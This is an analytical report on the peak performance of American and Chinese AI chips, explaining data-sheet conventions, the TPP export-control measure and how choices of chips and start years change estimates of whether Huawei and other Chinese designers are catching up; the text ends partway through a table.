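# Peak performance of American and Chinese AI chips, and whether China is catching up

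## What peak performance measures and what makes a chip American or Chinese

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning. Companies link them together, often by the tens of thousands, to train and run AI models. American firms, above all NVIDIA, design the most powerful ones, with competition from Chinese firms, above all Huawei. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Much of the argument over that policy depends on how far the Chinese chips trail and whether they are gaining. Analysts usually start with the peak performance listed on each chip's data sheet, which is the most arithmetic operations per second that the chip can do in theory. The figure depends on several conventions, and comparing figures that follow different ones can easily introduce an error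 of a factor of two or more.

### How to read a data sheet

Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they do many of these steps at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how NVIDIA adapted its GPUs to this work. In 2017 the company added Tensor Cores, circuits that operate on whole small matrices. Each core in the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock. The result has 16 entries and each needs four multiply-accumulates, so one core did 64 of them per tick.

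By industry convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Peak performance is therefore twice the number of multiply-accumulates all the units together can do per tick, times the number of ticks per second. For floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), it is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion. The calculation assumes that every unit is busy on every tick. Real workloads achieve only a share of the peak, known as utilization.

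A chip's peak performance depends on the number format it uses. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move, so a chip typically does about twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, does 989 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. Designers have kept adding shorter formats, and Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular account of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for comparing the best figure from each generation regardless of format. They calculate that mixing FP16 with formats down to FP4 gives an estimate of progress nearly double their own.

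Peak figures also depend on whether they assume sparsity. Since 2020, NVIDIA's Tensor Cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, which doubles the figure a manufacturer can advertise. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of its computing cluster, lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for FP16, with an asterisk indicating that the figure without sparsity is half as large. Comparing the sparse figure with an ordinary, or dense, figure for a Chinese chip doubles the apparent American lead. Dense figures are the sounder basis for comparison because most matrices do not have zeros in the required pattern.

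The word "chip" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device. Current manufacturing equipment cannot make a die much larger than about 850 square millimeters. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, explains in its analysis of Huawei's prospects that designers get past this limit by placing several dies side by side in one package. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation joins two large dies, and so does Huawei's Ascend 910C. Data sheets normally give the total for the package, so a company can double the performance of its "chip" by putting twice as much silicon in the package, without improving the silicon itself.

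The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, largely determines how much arithmetic circuitry fits on each square millimeter, because it sets how densely the manufacturer can pack transistors. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so their yield, the share of dies that work, is lower.

A data sheet also gives the chip's memory capacity and bandwidth. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic dies and connect to them through thousands of very short wires. Memory bandwidth is how much data can pass between the memory and the logic dies each second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Its FP8 peak divided by that bandwidth is about 590, so the chip has to do roughly 590 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units from waiting for data.

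Peak performance doesn't include memory bandwidth, which differs between the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950. Both versions use the same compute die and have the same peak of 1 petaFLOPS in FP8. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, so at its peak it can do 625 operations for each byte it reads from memory. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, or 250 operations per byte. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It intends the 950DT for training and for decode, the stage at which the model writes its answer piece by piece and must keep rereading its parameters from memory. The 950DT should be much faster at decode, even though the two versions have the same peak performance.

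### Total processing performance

To compare chips that use different number formats, analysts often borrow a measure from American export law called total processing performance, or TPP. Its current definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued by the branch of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. In simplified form:

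TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

The rule doubles a chip's multiply-accumulates to get the operations listed on data sheets, then multiplies them by the number of bits in the format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest product counts. Only dense figures qualify, and the products for all the processing units on the chip are added together. Multiplying by the number of bits roughly cancels the speed gained from using shorter numbers. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

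For the H100 and Huawei's two most recent generations, the sums are:

- H100: 989 × 16, or about 15,800. FP8 gives the same result, since 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800.
- Ascend 910C: 752 × 16, or about 12,000.
- Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8, or 2,000 × 4, which both make 8,000.

The figure for the 910C is less certain than the other two. Analysts commonly use 752 teraFLOPS, but in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech on Huawei's plans, the company executive Eric Xu gave "up to 300 PFLOPS" for a system of 384 of these chips. That is about 780 teraFLOPS per chip, which would raise the TPP to 12,500. The difference is small, but the inputs to these calculations are company figures, which are sometimes rounded.

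On either figure, the 950 scores about a third lower than the chip it succeeds, which is odd for a new flagship. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire takes this as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to produce advanced chips inside China. Epoch AI points to the smaller amount of silicon. The 910C has two compute dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield. The two explanations are broadly compatible. Because the area fell by 40 percent and the TPP by only a third, the 950 has slightly more TPP per square millimeter than the 910C.

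The 950 does have an advantage over the 910C for models that run acceptably in FP4. It can perform 2,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, well over twice the 910C's FP16 figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 910C supports neither FP8 nor FP4, and its shortest listed format is an 8-bit integer. This difference may be why Epoch AI describes the 950 as Huawei's most powerful chip while McGuire ranks the 910C above it. McGuire's ranking is correct by TPP, which Epoch AI also uses to convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. On this scale, a 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 about half.

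The choice of the best Chinese chip also affects the performance ratio, which is the best American chip's peak divided by the best Chinese chip's. NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell generation, reaches 13.5 petaFLOPS in FP4, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. That is 6.75 times the TPP of an Ascend 950 but only 4.5 times that of a 910C.

TPP counts only a chip's highest-scoring number format, so adding circuitry for FP4 raises the score even though it doesn't help a customer training a model in 16-bit numbers. TPP also does not measure memory, so the 950PR and the 950DT have the same score.

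### Whose chip is it?

Analysts usually assign an AI chip to the country where its designer has its headquarters, regardless of who manufactures it. If they went by place of manufacture instead, NVIDIA's leading chips would count as Taiwanese, because they are made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs the world's most advanced chip foundries. Many of Huawei's chips would also count as Taiwanese, since TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, in breach of US export rules.

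American export law applies a similar test to buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the office or data center receiving them is in another country.

The main chip families, with the years in which they appeared, are these:

| Chips | Designer | Country | Years |
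|---|---|---|---|
| V100, A100, H100, Blackwell, Rubin | NVIDIA | United States | 2017, 2020, 2022, 2024, 2026 |
| Instinct | AMD | United States | from 2017 |
| TPU (tensor processing unit) | Google | United States | from 2015 |
| Ascend | Huawei | China | from 2018 |
| MLU | Cambricon | China | from 2018 |
| Hanguang, PPU | T-Head, owned by Alibaba | China | from 2019 |
| BR | Biren | China | from 2022 |

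Epoch AI maintains a public database of over 180 AI chips. It takes the figures mainly from data sheets and leaves an entry blank where a company has not published a figure.

When origin is defined by headquarters, a chip can be Chinese even if it was manufactured abroad. Its peak performance reflects both the skill of its Chinese designers and the manufacturing available to them, so an improvement is not necessarily evidence of progress in Chinese factories. Origin also doesn't depend on who uses the chip. An NVIDIA processor in a Beijing data center is still an American chip, although the computing power belongs to its Chinese owner.

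### The export controls in outline

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the main controls on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). McGuire summarizes the chip provisions as a ban on selling China anything at least as capable as NVIDIA's A100. The same package restricted equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2023 the bureau simplified the test and based it on TPP. A data-center chip fell under the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters. The density threshold covers small but efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Sellers could apply for a license to ship to China, but applications faced a presumption of denial. NVIDIA designed less powerful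 chips, such as the H20, for the Chinese market.

The Ascend 910C and 950 are well above the controls' 4,800 threshold, which matters because the controls also bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign foundries such as TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), effective December 2. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes these memory controls as part of an effort to delay China's development of advanced AI.

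A year later, the US loosened its export controls. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 is close to an H100 with faster memory. The implementing rule took effect on January 15, 2026, and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists the limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which admits the H200 but not the B300. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Del Sozzo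 and colleagues calculate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, although the H200 still needs a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the most recent changes, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, like those online shops and social media use, are exempt. The rule also requires licenses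 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this country-based requirement.

The rule also covers manufacturing. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unvetted designer was a restricted AI chip, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the bureau has now narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption. The designer's headquarters matters here too. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), firms based outside Taiwan and two listed groups of countries cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, which has excluded companies in Israel as well as China.

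## Growth rates calculated from chip data sheets

The obvious way to check whether Chinese chips are catching up is to plot each country's peak performance against release dates and compare the slopes. Two groups have done this with Epoch AI's database and reached opposite answers. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that American performance was rising faster. China has released so few leading chips that a single chip, or the choice of starting year, can change the answer.

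### Fitting a growth rate

Chip performance tends to grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, so analysts describe it with an exponential curve:

P = A × e^(b × t)

Here P is peak performance, t is the release date in years, A is the starting level and b determines the growth rate. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln P = ln A + b × t, which an ordinary regression can fit to the data. The annual growth rate is e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b. If b is 0.307, for example, performance grows by 36 percent a year and doubles about every 2.3 years. Logarithms also keep the newest chips from dominating the result. On an ordinary scale, an 11 percent gain from 2,250 to 2,500 teraFLOPS counts for twice as much as a doubling from 125 to 250.

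The analyst also has to decide which chips to include. A trend line fitted to all chips describes the typical product, while one fitted only to record chips (those that beat every earlier chip from the same country) describes the frontier. Del Sozzo and colleagues made a similar comparison for NVIDIA. They found that FP16 performance grew by 62.3 percent a year across all 102 of the company's data-center GPUs since 2007, and by 68.7 percent a year when they counted only the best GPU of each year.

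Fitting a line to all chips rather than only the best ones makes little difference for NVIDIA, but it could matter a great deal for a country with a young chip industry. If Chinese firms began with small, low-power chips and later moved to large ones, a line through all their chips would rise steeply even if their best chips were falling further behind the American ones.

### Why published doubling times differ

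Published estimates of overall progress, without any split by country, already cover a wide range:

| Source | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, introducing its database | GPUs, leaving out gains from tensor cores and shorter formats | about 20% | about 3.8 years |
| Rahman | 16-bit performance, many vendors | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16, all NVIDIA data-center GPUs | 62% | 1.43 years |
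| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16, best NVIDIA GPU of each year | 69% | 1.32 years |

Over ten years, performance grows about 22-fold at 36 percent a year and about 127-fold at 62 percent a year.

The 36 percent comes from Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024). Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their own figure is so much higher. The first is that Epoch AI's sample covers about 170 devices from many vendors and weights rarely used chips as heavily as popular ones, while theirs covers only the dominant supplier's data-center GPUs.

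The other reason is that the two sources treat Tensor Cores, NVIDIA's circuits for matrix arithmetic, differently. Epoch AI records performance with and without them in separate columns, so the A100's FP16 performance appears as 312 teraFLOPS in one and 78 in the other. Trends calculated within each column leave out the jump between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a single trend and use the Tensor Core figure as soon as a GPU has one, so their growth rate includes the jump. *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 teraFLOPS for NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and 125 for the V100 of 2017, a sixfold gain in a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use 32-bit figures for GPUs that predate FP16 hardware, so the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers raises their growth rate too.

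Pooling the figures seems right for measuring what AI developers gained, since they run their matrix arithmetic on the fastest circuits available. But the switch to matrix circuits happened only once, and NVIDIA had made it by 2017, before the first Chinese chips in these comparisons appeared. A comparison with China therefore needs an American growth rate that starts after the switch. Fitting a line to the record-setting American chips from the V100 onward, with the figures that Blablová and Rahman use, gives about 50 percent a year.

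### Epoch AI's comparison of July 2025

Blablová and Rahman compared Chinese chips with "Western" ones, but all the Western chips they list are American, made by NVIDIA or AMD. The table below combines their list of the leading chip on each side in each year with the specifications they give, and adds the performance ratio. Performance figures are for FP16, in teraFLOPS.

| Year | Leading American chip | Leading Chinese chip | Ratio |
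|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100: 125 | none listed | |
| 2018 | V100: 125 | none listed | |
| 2019 | V100: 125 | Ascend 910: 256 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | A100: 312 | Ascend 910: 256 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | AMD MI250X: 383 | Ascend 910: 256 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | Ascend 910B: 376 (Biren BR100: 1,024) | 2.6 (1.0) |
| 2023 | AMD MI300X: 1,307 | Ascend 910B: 376 (Biren BR100: 1,024) | 3.5 (1.3) |
| 2024 | B200: 2,250 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 3.0 |
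| 2025 | B300: 2,500 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 3.3 |

The paper names the Ascend 920 as the Chinese leader for 2025, but Huawei had not published the chip's specifications, so the 910C remains in the last row.

Their main finding is that the gap in peak performance shrank from about ten times in 2018 to three times in 2025, based on a comparison of the B200 with the 910C. They report a similar trend in memory bandwidth, which grew by about 24 percent a year for Chinese chips and 13 percent for others from 2017 to 2025. They thought Chinese chips might match the others in bandwidth as early as the next generation, though export controls on high-bandwidth memory could prevent it.

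They found that the 910B and the H100 offered about the same peak performance per dollar. The 910B had about a third of the H100's performance at about a third of the price, roughly $16,000 against $44,000. NVIDIA's NVLink, which connects chips to each other, was more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei's newer Unified Bus narrowed the gap but still had less than half of NVLink's bandwidth.

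Despite this, they expected manufacturing and software to keep China at least one hardware generation behind the United States. They used "closing the gap" to refer only to specifications on paper, and even that narrower claim fits poorly with their own tables.

### Changing the starting year

The tenfold gap was in 2018, and China was ahead a year later, according to figures from the same source. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019 and advertised it as the most powerful AI processor in the world. VentureBeat's *Huawei details AI chips for training and inference* (2019) gives its peak as 256 teraFLOPS in FP16, about twice that of the V100.

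From 2019 to 2024, the best Chinese chip went from 256 to 752 teraFLOPS and the best American chip from 125 to 2,250. Over five years that is:

- China: (752 ÷ 256)^(1/5) = 1.24, or 24 percent a year
- United States: (2,250 ÷ 125)^(1/5) = 1.78, or 78 percent a year

Moving the start by one year therefore turns a rapidly closing gap into a rapidly widening one. However, the new result is not very reliable, because starting in 2019 inflates the American growth rate. NVIDIA's V100 was then two years old and close to replacement, while Huawei's Ascend 910 was new. NVIDIA released the A100 in May 2020, which ended Huawei's lead on paper after about nine months.

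Comparing chips that came out at about the same time removes most of this distortion. The A100 had 1.2 times the peak performance of the Ascend 910, the H100 had 2.6 times that of the 910B, and the B200 had 3.0 times that of the 910C. The American lead still grows, but mostly between 2020 and 2022. Since then the ratio has moved between 2.6 and 3.5 without a clear direction, and it was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023.

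Other specifications show the same reversal. In 2019, the Ascend 910 had a memory bandwidth of 1,280 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the V100. By 2024, the B200 had 8,000 and the 910C had 3,200, so the leading American chip's bandwidth had grown by 55 percent a year and the Chinese chip's by 20 percent. The Ascend 910 had about twice the V100's performance per watt, while the 910C had about half the B200's. The leading American and Chinese chips offered equal performance per dollar in 2022, but in 2024 the B200 offered more than twice as much as the 910C. Blablová and Rahman had to estimate some of the prices.

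The growth rates of 24 percent a year for Chinese bandwidth and only 13 percent for the rest most likely come from fitting lines through many chips, not just the leaders. Other estimates are higher than 13 percent. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, or about 18 percent growth a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 23 percent for all NVIDIA data-center GPUs and 30 percent for the best ones. For GPUs with GDDR, a cheaper memory than HBM, their results imply only about 13 percent. A sample with many such cards could therefore produce a slow Western trend even while the leading chips improved quickly.

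The growth rates do not point to early parity in bandwidth either. If bandwidth grows 24 percent a year for Chinese chips and 13 percent for American ones, closing the 2.5-fold gap would take about ten years. Huawei's next-generation Ascend 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, half that of Nvidia's B300.

### The Chinese chip of 2018

Blablová and Rahman do not name the Chinese chip behind the tenfold gap. The best fit among the known candidates is Huawei's Ascend 310, with 8 teraFLOPS in FP16, though the V100 is 15.6 times as fast. Measured from that chip, China would be catching up fast, with performance growing by 113 percent a year up to the 910C in 2024, compared with 62 percent for the American leaders over the same six years.

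But the Ascend 310 was a small chip for running models, not a rival to the V100. It draws 8 watts, compared with the V100's 300, and VentureBeat notes that it includes a decoder for 16 channels of high-definition video, which is useful for analyzing camera feeds. Its peak performance per watt was more than twice the V100's. Huawei's best figure rose 32-fold in about a year when it followed the 310 with the Ascend 910, mostly because the 910 was a large chip for training models.

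China also had a much stronger chip in 2018. Reuther and colleagues list the MLU100, which the Chinese designer Cambricon introduced that year, at 64 teraFLOPS in FP16. They give the same figure for Kunlun, which the search company Baidu announced in July 2018. The V100's peak was only about twice that. Chinese growth from the MLU100 to the 910C is 51 percent a year, below the American 62 percent, and the American lead widens from two times to three.

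The MLU100 is the more likely baseline, since only record chips count and the Ascend 310 did not beat it. Blablová and Rahman may instead have meant the distance between two fitted lines, in which case the small chips of China's early years would still lower the start of the Chinese line and make it steeper. Either way, the tenfold gap mainly reflects the kind of chip that Chinese companies were making in 2018, so it is a poor baseline for measuring progress at the frontier.

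### The Biren BR100

In 2022 Biren, a Shanghai startup, presented a GPU called the BR100 with a peak of 1,024 teraFLOPS in FP16. The H100 had 989, so China briefly led again on paper, though the BR100 had only about half the H100's memory bandwidth. The BR100 never reached the market in quantity, because Biren relied on TSMC to manufacture it and US export controls cut off the supply. Blablová and Rahman list it with a note that customers could not buy it.

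The chip counts fully as evidence of design skill, since it suggests that a Chinese team with access to the best foundry could match NVIDIA's arithmetic performance, but it is almost no evidence of what Chinese AI companies can use. Epoch AI defines a chip's release date as the day when someone could first buy it, rent it or use it for machine learning, so under a strict reading a chip that never went on sale may not have one.

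If the BR100 is included, Chinese peak performance quadruples between 2019 and 2022, growing 59 percent a year, faster than the American rate of 50 percent. Growth then stops, and no Ascend chip released since, including the 910C and the 950, has matched the BR100 in total processing performance. A trend line through record chips doesn't show this stop because it has no points for years without a new record.

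### How much a few chips can prove

The next table shows how much the Chinese growth rate depends on which chips are included. Each figure comes from a line fitted to FP16 performance by release year. The comparable American figure, from seven record chips between 2017 and 2025, is 50 percent.

| Chinese chips included | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910, 910B, 910C | 23% |
| The same three and the Cambricon MLU100 | 41% |
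| The same three and the Ascend 310 | 81% |
| Ascend 910 and Biren BR100 | 59% |
| MLU100, Ascend 910 and BR100 | 90% |

The first two rows cover large chips that companies could sell, and in both, peak performance is growing more slowly for Chinese chips than for American ones. The Chinese rate is faster only if the data also include either an 8-watt chip or one that never went into volume production.

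Even the first row is statistically weak. With only three points, a 90 percent confidence interval for Chinese growth runs from a decline of 16 percent a year to a rise of 80 percent. The American interval, 40 to 61 percent, lies inside the Chinese one, so a regression on these chips alone can't rule out that the two countries are improving at the same rate. The evidence for a widening gap comes more from the matched pairs of chips, where the American lead grew each time, than from any fitted line.

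Release dates add more uncertainty. Huawei announced the Ascend 910's planned specifications at an event in 2018 and launched the chip a year later, according to the company's launch text, published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. Dating chips by announcement would put China ahead by a factor of two in 2018, a year for which Blablová and Rahman found it behind by a factor of ten. The growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of date, since moving the Ascend 910 back to 2018 lowers Chinese growth up to 2024 from 24 percent a year to 20 percent.

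Sources also disagree about the performance figures, especially for Chinese chips. Reuther and colleagues list the original Ascend 910 at 320 teraFLOPS and the 910C at 256, which would mean that the performance of Huawei's best chip fell between 2019 and 2024. They list the B200 at 4,500, which is twice the dense figure and presumably assumes sparsity. Comparing that figure with the 910C's gives an American lead of almost 18 times instead of three. Their list is useful for finding chips that other sources leave out, but growth rates calculated from it would be unreliable because it mixes conventions.

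The figures in the July 2025 comparison imply that the 910B gained 120 teraFLOPS over the original 910. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the official gain between the two series at 80 teraFLOPS and attributes only three-quarters of that to better hardware. It also found that Huawei had reduced the number of active cores, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at its Chinese manufacturer. If CSET is right, the growth rate in the first row of the table, though slow, may still slightly overstate Huawei's progress between 2019 and 2022.

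The American figures also depend on whether a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer counts as a chip. The American company Cerebras built its 2019 computer, the CS-1, around a single processor of this kind, and Reuther and colleagues list the computer at 2,650 teraFLOPS. Counting the processor as a chip would turn China's twofold lead in 2019 into a tenfold deficit. Analysts usually leave it out, which is reasonable given that the CS-1 draws 15 kilowatts, but this is another judgment that can't be settled from the data sheets.

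### Comparisons since July 2025

Ríos and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, published the other comparison by country in June 2026. They took Epoch AI's chart of hardware performance, colored the chips by the manufacturer's country and drew a trend line for each country. The American line rises faster, and most of the chips at the top come from NVIDIA. The chart was a small part of a study of the hardware that developers use to train their models, and the text gives neither the growth rates nor the rule for choosing chips. The chart is useful mainly because it shows that the database Blablová and Rahman used can also support the opposite conclusion. The result also matches McGuire's conclusion six months earlier, based largely on company roadmaps, that Huawei was falling further behind.

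Newer chips strengthen that conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page dates the latest update of the hardware database to November 19, 2026. The main new Chinese flagship since the July 2025 comparison is the Ascend 950. Its FP8 peak suggests about 500 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, so the 910C remains Huawei's best chip in FP16. If the 910C still represents China in 2026 and the B300 the United States, growth since 2019 is 17 percent a year for China and 53 percent for the United States. Including NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation would raise the American rate. The B300 has 3.3 times the 910C's performance in FP16, lower than the ratio of 4.5 for total processing performance because the B300 is unusually fast in FP4.

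The lag in years has grown more steadily than the ratio. Huawei released the 910B in 2022, about a year after an American chip had reached the same FP16 performance. For the 910C in 2024, the delay was about two years. The 950 still falls well short of the H100 of 2022, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's current lag at four years. Part of the latest increase comes from the 950's smaller dies, so it may reflect the limits on Huawei's manufacturing more than the quality of its designs.

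## How much of the American trend comes from NVIDIA's top chips

The American trend line also depends on a handful of chips, and NVIDIA designed most of them. In Blablová and Rahman's list, NVIDIA holds the American FP16 record in every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2021 and 2023, when AMD led. If the American lead depended on one exceptional company, it would be weaker evidence about the two countries' chip industries, and probably easier to lose.

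The year 2025 may be another exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues give AMD's MI355X 1.12 times the FP16 peak of NVIDIA's B300, while Blablová and Rahman list the B300 at 2,500 teraFLOPS, the same as AMD lists for the MI355X. They differ because the B300 peaks at about 2,250 teraFLOPS in an eight-GPU server and 2,500 in a 72-GPU rack. The same is true of its predecessor, the B200, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists the racks built from the two chips at the same 180 petaFLOPS in FP16. The 11 percent gain from the B200 to the B300 in the July 2025 comparison therefore seems to come from setting a server figure against a rack figure. When both chips are compared in the same kind of machine, NVIDIA's FP16 record didn't rise in 2025.

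### The trend without NVIDIA

Three other American companies design large AI chips. AMD sells GPUs, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and rent them to customers. The table shows the performance ratio if only these three companies' chips represent the United States. Performance is in FP16 teraFLOPS. The Chinese column leaves out Biren's BR100, which never went into volume production.

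| Year | Best American chip without NVIDIA | Best Chinese chip | Ratio without NVIDIA | Ratio with NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AMD MI250X: 383 | Ascend 910: 256 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | AMD MI250X: 383 | Ascend 910B: 376 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | AMD MI300X: 1,307 | Ascend 910B: 376 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | AMD MI300X: 1,307 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | AMD MI355X: 2,500 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
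| 2026 | AMD MI455X: 5,000 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The American lead no longer depends on NVIDIA alone. In 2022, NVIDIA was the only one of the four companies with a clear advantage over Huawei. By 2025, AMD and Google each had a chip with more than three times the peak performance of Huawei's 910C. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* lists Google's late-2025 chip, the TPU7x, at 2,307 teraFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16 on these chips.

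The best non-NVIDIA American chip also improved faster than the best Chinese chip, by 60 percent a year from the MI250X to the MI355X, compared with 31 percent over the same four years. Google's *TPU history report* puts the TPU v2 of 2017 at about 45 teraFLOPS, and growth from there to the MI355X is 65 percent a year. Both rates are above the 50 percent for American record chips as a whole because AMD and Google were catching up with NVIDIA.

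The 2026 row is less certain. AMD dates the launch of the MI455X to July 23, 2026, but TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* describes the launch as effectively on paper. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU does 4,000 teraFLOPS in FP16, and Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Amazon began offering servers with it in December 2026. Using Rubin instead of the MI455X would make the ratio 5.3.

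Amazon's chips are the exception. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists Trainium3 at 671 teraFLOPS in 16-bit formats, below the 910C's 752 and almost unchanged from Trainium2's 667. The new generation improved FP8 performance instead, roughly doubling it to 2,517 teraFLOPS. Trainium3's total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 20,100, or 1.7 times the 910C's. Its successor is not due until the second half of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). An American trend based on Amazon alone would therefore show a much smaller lead over China.

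### NVIDIA's narrowing advantage at home

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-center GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel for each year since 2017. NVIDIA had just introduced Tensor Cores that year, and its V100 had 5.1 times the FP16 performance of AMD's best GPU. AMD added its own matrix circuits in 2020, and Intel followed in 2022. Intel's Max 1550 roughly matched NVIDIA's H100 in 2023, but Intel's next data-center GPU was a more general-purpose product and fell far behind.

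Which company leads depends on the number format. In 2025 NVIDIA led AMD by a factor of about seven in 32-bit arithmetic, while AMD led by a factor of 63 in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations use. Neither format matters much for AI. Memory capacity and bandwidth were similar, since both companies use HBM, and AMD's MI355X drew 27% more power than NVIDIA's B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues still don't expect a large shift in the market, partly because NVIDIA's software, CUDA, is more efficient and more widely supported than rival software.

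In 2025 NVIDIA, AMD and Google each had a separately designed chip that reached between 2,250 and 2,500 teraFLOPS at 16-bit precision. This suggests that much of the American lead over China comes from what the three companies share, above all access to leading foundries and the newest memory. Biren's BR100, a Chinese chip designed to be made by TSMC, also supports this explanation because it matched the H100 on paper.

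### Formats, dies and the silicon itself

NVIDIA's headline figure rose 6.8-fold in three years, from 1,979 teraFLOPS for the H100 (in FP8) to 13,500 for the B300 (in FP4). Most of that increase came from a shorter number format and a second die.

At the same number format, the B300's peak performance is 2.3 times the H100's in the eight-GPU server version and 2.5 times in the rack version. But the B300 has two logic dies and the H100 has one, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The improvement per die is therefore only 14 to 26 percent.

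The next table splits the gains of three companies in the same way. The headline gain compares each chip's highest floating-point figure and is the product of the other three columns.

| Step | Headline gain | From a shorter format | From more dies | From each die at the same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 to B300 (server version) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.14 |
| Google TPU v6e to TPU7x | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.26 |
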